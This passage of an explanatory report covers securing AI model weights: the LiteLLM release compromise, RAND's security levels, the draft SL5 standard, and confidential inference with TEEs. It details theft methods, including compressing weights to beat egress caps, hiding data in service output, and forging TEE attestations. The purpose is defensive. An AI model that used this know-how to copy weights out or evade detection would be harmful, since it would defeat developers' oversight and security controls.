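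The registered details also have to be narrow. If the owner registers only the repository and the workflow, anyone who can edit that workflow can publish. PyPI lets the owner also name a GitHub environment, where the job waits until a chosen person approves it. This hinders an intruder with an ordinary developer's account, but not one who can change the environment's rules.

### Signing without a stored key

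After March, LiteLLM signed its Docker images with cosign, an open-source signing tool. Every release used the same private key, and customers checked the signatures with the matching public key. A thief who copied the private key could sign malicious images on any computer. LiteLLM replaced the key on 23 October, two days after the attack, and customers then had to find the new public key and confirm that it was genuine.

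On 15 November LiteLLM announced that it had switched to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. Keyless signing still uses a key, but the key exists only for a few minutes. The job creates a new key pair and gets an identity token from GitHub. It sends the token and the public key to a certificate authority, a service that certifies who holds a key. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, stating that the public key belongs to a job from this repository and workflow.

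The job then signs the image with the private key, records the signature in a public log and deletes the private key. Months later, a customer can check that the signature matches the image, that the certificate names LiteLLM's release workflow, and that the log entry dates from the minutes when the certificate was valid.

Anyone with a GitHub account can get a certificate for their own repository, so a customer who checks that a signature is valid but not whose name is in the certificate would accept an image signed by a stranger. A job in the lookalike "Berri-AI" repository could have produced a valid signature under its own name. Customers should have a program compare the exact name, since few people would notice the extra hyphen.

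### When the intruder controls the job

Neither trusted publishing nor keyless signing would have stopped version 1.107.0. LiteLLM was already using trusted publishing in October, and PyPI accepted the package because the request came from LiteLLM's release process. Keyless signing would have given the malicious image a valid certificate with the correct repository on it, because a signature can prove which job produced a file but not whether the job was given bad code. Adobe had the same problem with its signing service in 2012.

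Keyless signing would have helped the investigators because it records each signature in a public log run by someone else. The intruder deleted LiteLLM's own records of the release jobs but could not have deleted the log entry, which would have shown when the job signed the image and which version of the workflow it used. Staff could also have set up an alert for unexpected entries in LiteLLM's name. An alert at 4:40 in the morning might have saved them some of the 80 minutes they took to notice.

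To block such a release, a company needs an approval that the owner of its GitHub organisation can't switch off. It could, for example, keep publishing permission on a separate system, with different administrators who confirm each release. This slows urgent fixes, and LiteLLM had relaxed its laptop rule to avoid such delays. A company that expects to need faster releases could register a second approved device beforehand instead of dropping the requirement.

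Another approach is to compare each package with the public source code. In both attacks, only the published packages contained malware. LiteLLM made this comparison after March for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, and Dholakia and Jaffer report that all of them matched. An outside party could do the same for each new release before customers install it. Compiled programs are harder to compare because two builds of the same code can differ in harmless ways unless the developers make their builds repeatable.

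Customers can protect themselves by waiting a day before installing new releases. All three malicious versions were gone from PyPI in under two hours, so a company that did this would have avoided both attacks. The wait also delays security fixes by a day. That would have been acceptable for LiteLLM's database flaw in April, because the first observed attack came more than a day after the alert. But companies need a way to skip the wait when attackers are already using a flaw. Waiting works only if someone else examines the new release in the meantime. Security companies scan new packages on PyPI automatically, but malware that stays inactive for a week might get past both the scanners and the delay.

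## Storing model weights: RAND's security levels and the draft SL5 standard

An API key stolen from a build machine can leave a company's network in a fraction of a second. Model weights take longer to send out because they are so large, and an egress limit can slow the transfer further. A developer can also reduce the number of places where a thief could find the weights. Both measures require the developer to know where the copies are.

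### Where copies of a weight file arise

RAND considers five environments in which a developer must protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and "on-premises" deployment, in which another organisation runs the model. Suppose a developer has a 2-terabyte model that passes through all five.

During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. The last checkpoints are almost as capable as the finished model. The developer then stores the finished file and backs it up. Each data centre that serves customers downloads its own copy, and every group of servers there loads the weights into memory. Researchers train altered versions, which are as large as the original and keep most of its abilities. A partner company also gets a copy for its own servers.

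The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how quickly copies add up.

| Stage | Copies on disk | Decrypted copies in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 checkpoints | 1 |
| Storage and backup | 2 | 0 |
| Public service in four data centres | 4 | 100 |
| Internal use | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 6 | 3 |
| Partner | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 119 |

The developer can encrypt the 24 copies on disk, but the processors need the other 119 in readable form. Old checkpoints and research versions are probably the easiest to forget, since no customer depends on them. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways to steal weights, and notes that one such copy is enough for a theft even if everything else is secure.

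The two leaks that RAND counted in 2024 both involved copies on machines belonging to someone else, where a developer can do little about security. Meta's LLaMA leaked online in March 2023 after Meta shared it with outside researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that Mistral had supplied to a customer and that performed close to GPT-4's level.

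Public reports are a poor guide to how often thieves have stolen model weights. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Such intruders usually stay hidden for years.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND's framework matches five levels of security to five classes of attacker. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights ("attack vectors"). These range from ordinary methods, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software, to ones that require spies, burglars or influence over a supplier. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 against real systems.

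The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each vector against an average technology company. They judged eight of the 38 vectors to be out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes in their work on research know-how and list the resources of each class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Copies and access | Interfaces and encryption |
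|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Keep weights inside the company; control and log access | Encrypt weights as far as practical |
| SL2 | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Keep weights only on servers; track copies across the network; require strong login methods | Keep all encryption keys in a KMS; encrypt weights in transit |
| SL3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Centralise storage on dedicated devices; let fewer people in; require several people to approve sensitive actions | Let people use weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
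| SL4 | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million and a state's support | Isolate the storage; log all physical access | Limit the output rate in hardware; run models in trusted execution environments (TEEs) when available |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion and a state's infrastructure | Store weights on a fully isolated network, except those in production; supervise everyone who has access | Strictly limit outside connections; have no alternative way to retrieve a key |

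Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL5 bans retrieving keys, which removes a possible way in for an intruder. But if the developer loses a key, it also loses every copy of the weights encrypted with that key, so it would need another copy encrypted with a different key.

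RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Eight layers under one administrator would not meet that requirement, because an intruder with that administrator's access could defeat them all. LiteLLM's "independent" release controls failed this way against an intruder who had the owner's token.

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the strongest class of attackers. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

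### Few copies or many

Dividing 200 API keys among ten stores limits the damage from a break-in because each store has different keys. Storing model weights in more places increases the risk, because every copy contains the whole model and a thief needs only one. If each place has a 5% chance of being breached in a year, keeping ten copies instead of one raises the chance that the weights are stolen that year from 5% to 40%.

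RAND favours few copies because a developer can't reliably restrict or monitor access to weights that are scattered across its network. It calls centralising them on a limited number of guarded systems a prerequisite for many other controls. Protecting a few rooms to a high standard also costs less than protecting many.

Keeping weights in one guarded system creates a single target, which is a serious problem if the system holds several models, because one break-in could expose all of them. It matters less for a single model, since an intruder who found a poorly guarded copy elsewhere would get the same file. A developer can therefore keep few copies of each model and store different models in separate places with different administrators. METR limited its loss in a similar way by keeping the keys for unreleased models apart from other keys.

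Keeping only one copy of the weights also makes them easier to destroy. If a site has a 2% yearly chance of losing its data to fire or sabotage, a second independent site reduces the chance of losing both copies to 0.04%. But if the second copy is equally exposed to theft, it raises the chance that the weights are stolen from, say, 5% to almost 10%. Encrypting the backup avoids most of this increase if the key is stored elsewhere, for instance split among several holders.

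### The draft SL5 network

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026. The draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A prepared developer should be able to start operating at SL5 within six months of deciding to.

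The main intended user is a developer close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company's best model to be worth more for doing research than for answering customers' questions, so they can propose a network with no connection to the outside world.

This network is "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks, but it can include several distant sites joined by encrypted links. Each link has two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Everything on the network must be inside shielded areas with no wireless devices and no windows, unless safety rules require windows.

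Within the network, the protected weights stay in Weight Enclaves. An enclave contains the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training the model, running it or studying its internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network connection to any other enclave. Researchers elsewhere on the SL5 network can send the model questions and receive answers, but they can't read its weights. An intruder who takes over a researcher's computer couldn't read them either without also breaking into an enclave.

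Only code that the developer has tested and signed may run in an enclave. Staff can't write and try out code there, which will annoy researchers used to doing so. Experiments that AI models design and run take place in confined environments outside the enclaves, so their untested code never runs next to the weights.

Signed code can still do harm, as when LiteLLM's release process signed a malicious image. Thiergart and colleagues add that an intruder might combine several permitted operations, each harmless by itself, to leak data. The developer could have the AI chips check that operations run in an approved order, or permit only larger blocks of code that someone has examined as a whole. The draft standard calls both approaches promising but leaves open whether either would work for everything a developer needs to run.

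The isolated network still needs outside data. The draft requires all incoming data to go to a separate staging area, where the developer screens it for content designed to mislead or sabotage AI models. According to the draft, even the best available screening can't stop sophisticated attackers.

### How many people can reach the weights

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that developers can't secure a model unless they cut the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

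The draft requires two people to approve critical operations on protected models or on the keys that encrypt them. At least one must be a custodian who has passed the strictest of five levels of vetting. The developer can enforce two-person approval with software or by dividing a key between the two people. Two authorised people must also be present whenever someone is in a shielded area.

The benefit of this rule depends on how many people can approve a copy of the weights. Suppose any two of them can approve one together, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of coming under an attacker's control through a bribe, a threat or a stolen login. The table shows the chance that the attacker controls at least two of them within a year.

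| People with access | One can act alone | Two must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% |

Requiring a second approval makes a theft over 20 times less likely when ten people have access, but it hardly helps when 500 do, because the attacker will almost certainly find two people to approve it. The experts who wanted to cut the number of people with access have the better argument wherever access means being able to copy the file. But RAND notes that better interfaces can reduce the conflict between limiting access and staying productive. A researcher who can only query the model through an interface that prevents copying doesn't need to be counted among the 500.

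The 1% figure may be too low for employees a foreign state targets. RAND explains that a recruiter can hide who they work for. They can pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or as someone trying to slow AI development to an employee who fears it.

Two approvals also have to come from two people, whereas the intruder behind LiteLLM 1.107.0 supplied both with stolen tokens.

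### A physical cap on outbound data

An intruder who gets past these controls and into an enclave still has to move the weights out. The draft requires hardware that limits how much data can leave per second. Software inside the enclave cannot raise the limit, so it holds even if the intruder controls every computer there and nobody has noticed. The time needed is:

time = file size in bits ÷ bits per second

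A 2-terabyte file (16 trillion bits) takes about 185 days to send at 1 megabit per second and under two days at 100 megabits per second. The draft doesn't specify a cap, so developers must set one based on the size of their models and the attackers they expect.

Thiergart and colleagues say the cap depends on the weights being much larger than the output the enclave has to send, and that the developer needs other controls if they are not. The assumption seems reasonable for internal research. At one megabit per second, the enclave can send about 20,000 words of plain text every second, enough for some 4,000 AI agents to send five words a second each.

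A large public service, by contrast, can send out more data in a day than the whole weight file contains. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text, or 3 terabytes a day in total. A cap that allowed this traffic would have to be about 278 megabits per second, and at that rate an attacker could send out the whole file in 16 hours.

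Dividing the service among 100 sites would reduce each site's share to 2.8 megabits per second, so stealing the weights from one site would take 67 days. But the developer would need 100 copies of the weights, and an intruder who controlled all the sites could steal a different part of the weights from each.

RAND's experts also disagreed about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others said they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use. Each view seems right for a different kind of system, since a tight cap suits an internal research model but would shut down a popular chatbot.

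Developers can set a tighter cap if they send less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or sending only a plan that weaker models outside the enclave carry out. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that produce images and speech, because images and audio take up far more space than text.

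By one estimate, a thief who can hide stolen data in about 0.02% of a public service's output would need about 16 years to steal a 3.6-terabyte model if the service sends only text. The same estimate is four months if each user also receives one image a day, and six days if each user also gets half an hour of speech.

### What compression does to the cap

These times assume the thief sends the file at full size. Brown and colleagues tested how far they could shrink a model and still recover most of its abilities with some further training. They used two small public models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25. The last two columns apply the compression factors to the 2-terabyte file, assuming it uses 16 bits per parameter.

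| Model | Size reduction | Score, before and after | 2 TB at 1 Mbit/s | 2 TB at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | None | No change | 185 days | 44 hours |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.9 times | 56.5 to 55.5 | 23 days | 5.6 hours |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 13.9 times | 56.5 to 54.9 | 13 days | 3.2 hours |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6 times | 56.5 to 48.4 | 7 days | 1.6 hours |
| Qwen2-7B | 5.3 times | 70.5 to 65.5 | 35 days | 8.4 hours |
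| Qwen2-7B | 7.1 times | 70.5 to 61.2 | 26 days | 6.3 hours |
| Qwen2-7B | 10.5 times | 70.5 to 48.5 | 18 days | 4.2 hours |

Brown and colleagues' tests support less compression than the 16 to 100 times they claim "with minimal trade-offs". The best result with a small loss is about 14 times, on the smaller model. The larger model lost five points at 5.3 times and almost half of its lead over guessing at 10.5 times.

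They also suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B could possibly be compressed by a factor of 160. They based this figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not fully evaluate the Llama models, so the study doesn't show how well the compressed versions would work. The Qwen results don't show whether larger models are easier to compress, because the larger Qwen model got only a twentieth as much training to repair the damage from compression. A 2-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per parameter has about a trillion parameters, over 100 times as many as either Qwen model tested.

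A thief gains less from compressing the weights if the developer has already compressed the model to run it more cheaply, which is common. A file that uses 4 bits per parameter would shrink by a factor of 3.5 instead of 14, so a 2-terabyte file of that kind would still take 53 days to send at 1 megabit per second after compression.

Even so, a developer should base the cap on the smallest version of the model that a thief would find useful. For a copy compressed 14-fold to take 185 days to steal, the developer would have to lower the cap from 1 megabit to 72 kilobits per second. That is enough for about 1,500 words a second, or 300 agents instead of 4,000.

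A cap only delays the theft, so the developer also has to detect it. In Brown and colleagues' model, a thief who faces the same chance p of detection each day has a probability of (1 − p)ᵀ of completing a T-day theft undetected.

| Daily chance of detection | Thief finishes in 185 days | Thief finishes in 13 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 87% |
| 3% | 0.4% | 67% |

At the 0.1% chance that Brown and colleagues assume, even a theft of the uncompressed weights would probably succeed. LastPass did not notice the copying of its backup for more than 13 days, so a 13-day delay would help little without better monitoring. Occasionally sending random test data out of the enclave would show the developer whether its alarms work. RAND's SL4 includes both automated and manual attempts to steal the weights.

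The study also tested defences that change the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made the compressed copy only 3 to 10% larger, which would add about a day to the 13-day theft. Another defence regularly rearranges the weights so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for a single layer, though rebuilding a whole model seemed much harder.

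Watermarking was more successful. It hides a mark in the weights that records when and where the developer made a copy. Adding the mark to one layer takes about a tenth of a second. The mark survived further training in tests, but the tests did not cover deliberate removal by a thief. If every server's copy has its own mark, the developer can work out which of its 143 copies leaked and close that route.

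### Training across several sites

The cap is a problem for developers who want to train one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates to the weights. An update that contains a 16-bit number for each of a trillion parameters is as large as the weight file itself. Sending one such update a day takes a connection of 185 megabits per second, which a thief could use to take the weights in a day. Compressing the updates would reduce the bandwidth needed, but a thief can compress the weights too.

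The draft therefore requires developers to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across distant sites infeasible or force developers to do it very differently. They speculate that sites could, for example, use a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and exchange updates by disk once a day.

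The draft SL5 standard leaves open whether a long-distance connection can be safe from a hostile state, even with several encryption devices in a row. It asks for evidence on this point and for other ways to train under the disk rule. Relaxing the rule would require more than a secure line, because encryption stops an outsider from reading the traffic, but an intruder inside one enclave could still use a fast connection to move the weights to the other. The intruder would then need to get past only the weaker of the two enclaves.

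Moving disks between sites also creates copies outside the enclaves, and the bandwidth cap does little to protect those. A thief who steals a disk needs only its 256-bit key to read it, and that key would pass through a cap of 1 megabit per second in about a quarter of a millisecond. Thiergart and colleagues want the keys kept inside the AI chips, where the host computer can't read them.

### What developers say about their own weights

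Developers' public statements about how they store weights cover much less than RAND's and the task force's recommendations. In an early statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, one company, apparently OpenAI, said it gave third parties access to its most capable models through an interface so that the weights "remain controlled". This avoids leaks from outside copies, which Meta and Mistral suffered. But the statement is the company's own account, and in it the company did not say how many internal copies existed or who could read them.

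Anthropic and OpenAI published policies in 2023 that tie the strength of their security to the risks of their models. RAND wrote in 2024 that such policies had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures. Many of its experts believed that organisations had already adopted many of the measures at the lower levels. Their opinion is informed, but RAND did not inspect the companies' systems.

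The SL5 draft thanks Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for their contributions. Thiergart and colleagues caution that these people do not necessarily endorse everything in it. Their involvement also doesn't show that any of the three companies has built a Weight Enclave. A developer could not have met the whole draft in March 2026 because the AI chips then on sale lacked some of the required protections.

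The researchers behind RAND's framework have since proposed a national effort to reach SL5, in an essay for IFP, a US think tank. Government involvement could help with vetting staff, since the draft SL5 standard expresses doubt that private companies can do this well enough on their own. It could also help with verification. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, but lists as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance.

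A developer could make its claims easier to judge without revealing much that would help a thief. It could publish the number of people who can copy the weights, say whether a hardware cap is in place, and let an outside team try to steal a dummy file the same size as the weights.

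## Decryption keys released only to verified hardware

Encrypted storage protects model weights only until a processor has to use them. In the earlier example, 119 of the 143 copies were decrypted in the memory of running machines, and whoever controls such a machine can normally read its memory.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes how a developer can run a model inside TEEs and give the decryption key only to a TEE that has proved which code it is running.

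### From encrypted weights to a running model

The design, called confidential inference, involves a developer who owns the weights, a customer who sends prompts and a provider who owns the machines. A small program called the loader runs inside the TEE and is the only software that handles the decrypted weights. It contains no secrets of its own, so all three parties can inspect its code. The weights reach the model in six steps:

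1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the file in cloud storage. The host, the machine that contains the TEE, downloads the file and passes it to the loader. The people who run the storage and the network see only ciphertext.
2. As the TEE starts, the hardware computes hashes of the loader and the software beneath it. Any change to the code changes these hashes, known as measurements.
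3. The loader creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurements and the temporary public key. The host's administrators can't alter it, because they don't have the hardware's signing key.
4. The host forwards the attestation to a key service, which holds the wrapping key. The service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the developer's policy. An administrator who has started a different program gets no key.
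5. The key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back. The host relays this reply but can't read it.
6. The loader decrypts the data key and then the weights, and loads the model onto an accelerator, the chip that does most of its calculations.

A thief who copies an attestation and sends it again gains nothing, because the matching private key exists only inside the original TEE.

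The developer no longer has to trust the people who run the storage, the network or the host with readable weights, but still has to trust the chip manufacturer, the people who write and build the loader, and anyone who can change the key service's policy.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit the design to running a finished model. Developers usually train models outside a TEE, so a readable copy exists before the design's first step. The paper suggests destroying that copy after encryption or moving training into a TEE. In the earlier example, confidential inference could cover the 100 decrypted copies that serve the public, but the old checkpoints on disk would need separate protection.

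### Who controls the key service

The key service controls who gets the weights, so its location matters as much as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three possible locations.

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's KMS | May already support attestation | The provider, or a thief with the developer's administrator account, can change the policy |
| A machine the developer controls | Separate from the cloud account | The developer must build it securely and protect its network connection |
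| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the TEE | Difficult to build, and some TEEs have no permanent storage |

The cloud provider's KMS is the most convenient place to keep the decryption key. But a thief who took over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, edit the key's policy and decrypt the weights without a TEE. The Resolv thieves gained use of a signing key in much the same way.

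If the key service runs on the developer's own machine, an attacker has to break into that machine as well as the cloud account. According to the paper, this setup eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems too strong, since an attacker who took over the machine could edit the policy there.

RAND's two highest security levels effectively require a key service inside the TEE, because RAND wants the key created and stored there. If that TEE has no permanent storage, the key exists only in memory, and a power failure would erase it.

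Wherever the key service runs, the developer has to keep its policy up to date. When someone finds a flaw in a loader, the developer must install a new version and also remove the flawed one from the approved list. Otherwise an intruder could start the old loader, pass the attestation check and use the flaw to take the weights.

A server needs the data key only when it loads the model, so the developer of a very sensitive model can keep the key service offline and connect it only for planned starts. A server that crashed at night would then be unable to reload the model until someone connected the key service.

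Some devices have to start without an internet connection, so they can't request a key from a key service. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) burned a key into the device's chip during setup and used it to decrypt small AI models in a TEE. This works offline, but the developer can't withhold the key if the device is later found to be compromised.

### Anthropic's own version

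Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a system the company was building on these principles. Most of the software that runs Claude would stay outside the trusted part, so engineers could change it often without endangering the weights. The loader would run in a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a physical one). It would accept only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it.

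Anthropic's version provides less isolation than the full design because the features needed to share encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. Anthropic planned instead to rely on its computing providers to secure the data centres and the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. An intruder who controlled the hypervisor could therefore presumably read the loader's memory, even if attestation had confirmed which code started.

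Anthropic was also considering a loader that would run the model on a request only if a safety classifier, a program that screens for harmful content, had signed it. An intruder who reached the servers could send prompts to the model but could not easily skip the screening. The company called all this early research and said it was too soon to predict what it would offer, so the post does not show how Anthropic protects Claude's weights today.

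Cohere, another AI developer, documents a product that runs models in TEEs. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, an Intel service checks the attestations. If the TEE is also Intel's, the customer relies on one company both to make the hardware and to confirm that it is genuine.

### What the accelerator protects

NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics processor (GPU) to support confidential computing, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). With this mode on, the hardware encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU and prevents the hypervisor from reading the GPU's memory. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the mode also encrypts the links between GPUs in one protected group. The largest such group is a single rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system. The mode does not protect connections between racks, and one unprotected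 machine in a cluster is enough to break the protection.

Sources disagree about whether weights are encrypted while they are in GPU memory. Hazy Research says the H100 encrypts all code and data on the GPU, including its memory. Jain and colleagues say the hardware only controls who may read the memory and leaves the weights unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Their account is more likely to be correct, since they cite a detailed study of NVIDIA's design and give a technical reason. If they are right, someone with the equipment to read the memory chips directly could bypass the access control.

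The GPU also depends on the main processor. A program on that processor handles the weights and the prompts before they reach the GPU, so it has to run in a TEE of its own. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100's, memory isolation and code checking also rely on that TEE. Breaking the processor's TEE therefore undermines the GPU's protection.

The draft SL5 standard would end this dependence. It requires each accelerator to keep its keys in a dedicated component that the host cannot reach, and to prove its identity with a key built in during manufacture. The accelerator, not the host, would control access to the accelerator's memory. It would have to block the host's access before decrypting anything and encrypt the results before restoring that access.

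With such a chip, the key service could send the data key straight to the accelerator, and the host would only pass along ciphertext. A broken TEE on the main processor would no longer expose the weights. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, shows that this is possible in principle. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and that developers must press chip makers for them while a chip is still being designed.

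Interest in this hardware extends beyond the SL5 task force. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked priorities for AI security by importance. They placed confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, helped design the study and sells security services to AI developers.

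### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a device placed on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, puts the cost of the devices at $50 to $1,000. Intel says both attacks could expose the attestation keys of SGX, one of its TEE technologies. WireTap took under 45 minutes to do this, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

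*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the threat to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable and AMD Zen 5 processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. The attacker needs physical access and control of the server's operating system. According to a report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes.

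The weakness comes from a trade-off in server processors between encryption strength and the amount of memory protected. The same data at the same memory location always produce the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values and learn from them. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers used stronger encryption but supported only 512 MB of protected memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB.

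The researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. The key let them sign attestations for code running outside any TEE. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and ran a language model application that appeared protected but was not. On the AMD machine, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a TEE.

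One target was Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes all share a master key kept in TEEs. Breaking into a single node was enough to get the key and read the whole network's confidential data.

A forged attestation defeats key release because the key service sends the data key to whoever holds the temporary private key. A thief may not have to enter the developer's data centre. If the policy accepts any genuine Intel processor, the thief can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and forge a request. The thief would still need the encrypted weights and a network connection to the key service.

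Chuang and colleagues recommend releasing keys only to a list of processors known to be in secure places. A thief would then have to reach one of the listed machines. The developer could remove a compromised machine from the list, which would stop it from getting more keys but not recover weights already taken.

### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel (2025) replied to TEE.fail that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix because these attacks are out of scope. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also lists physical attacks among the threats its confidential computing does not cover.

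Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Who is right depends on where the server is. A developer that rents machines in a guarded data centre is protected by the guards as well as the TEE, and can reasonably accept that the manufacturers don't cover physical attacks.

The limit is much harder to accept when the customer runs the model. NVIDIA proposes that companies run proprietary models on their own premises while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. The customer then has physical access to the hardware but must not be able to read the weights. This is a realistic concern, because the LLaMA and Mistral leaks both came from copies on other organisations' machines. RAND's two highest security levels also call for TEEs that resist physical attacks, a requirement that the processors broken by TEE.fail do not meet.

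### Fixes and attacks through software

TEE.fail will remain a threat for some time. Chuang and colleagues reported in 2026 that, according to Intel, no update can change how current processors encrypt memory. But manufacturers sometimes fix flaws they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, for example, lists updates from December 2025 for a different attack that also requires physical access.

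Another attack, Fabricked, needs no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious cloud provider could use the server's startup software to read memory protected by AMD's TEE and forge attestations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which seems to describe the same flaw, rates its severity 5.9 out of 10 and says that AMD has released or plans to release fixes for the affected processors. Developers should have the key service refuse to release keys to machines without the fix, since a dishonest provider has no reason to install it.

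A method called TDXRay lets a host trace which parts of memory a program in an Intel TEE uses. AMD's *TDXRay* classes such techniques as known and out of scope for AMD's own products. A record of memory use may reveal something about prompts or keys, though it is not a copy of the weights.

### What confidential computing costs

Jain and colleagues cite two studies showing that confidential computing adds a delay of about 10 to 20% when running models. That is higher than the less than 7% given earlier for TEEs, perhaps because the tests used different hardware and workloads. If each request takes 10 to 20% longer and each server still handles the same number at once, a service that needed 100 servers would need 110 to 120.

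Releasing decryption keys only to verified hardware costs a large developer a lot of money, but the cost is tiny compared with that of cryptographic methods that never decrypt the weights. Jain and colleagues say the added delay is one reason most models still run without this protection.

### Rearranging weights in memory

CloakLM, published in June 2026, is a weaker defence with lower overhead. It relies on the developer's own host, including its operating system and drivers, being trustworthy. It is meant to stop attacks from outside that host, such as from another customer's machine, a GPU on the same network or a person with a device on the server's internal connections.

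Serving software normally stores weights in large continuous blocks in a predictable order, which makes it easier for a thief who has copied the raw memory to work out which numbers belong together. CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters their contents across GPU memory. It also slows copying by filling the connection to the GPU with harmless traffic.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Once a model was running, CloakLM caused no measurable delay if it rearranged the memory at most about once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. Loading took 9 to 36 seconds longer, and each rearrangement took about 1.5 seconds per GPU.

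The researchers rebuilt 11 GB of a model from copied memory in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time when it was in use. The harmless traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, a delay that would not stop an attacker willing to wait.

The 64 MB result depends on the thief's method. CloakLM moves memory in 2 MB pieces, so 64 MB has 32 pieces, which can be arranged in about 3 × 10³⁵ ways. That is far too many to try, but a thief who could tell which two pieces belong side by side would have only 992 ordered pairs to check. Brown and colleagues undid a different kind of rearrangement for a single layer, so a better method may exist here too.

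The test of spying on the GPU connection was also limited, because the researchers simulated the attack instead of building the device and used a small image classifier, not a language model. They describe their goal as making theft more expensive, not impossible. An intruder who controls the host can read the map of where each piece is, so CloakLM can supplement a TEE but not replace one.

### Three intruders

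Someone who steals the storage disks gets encrypted weights and an encrypted data key. Neither is useful without the key service, but the thief can keep both and wait for someone to break into that service. The developer can keep a later break-in from exposing the stolen weights by encrypting its own copies with new keys and destroying every copy of the old ones.

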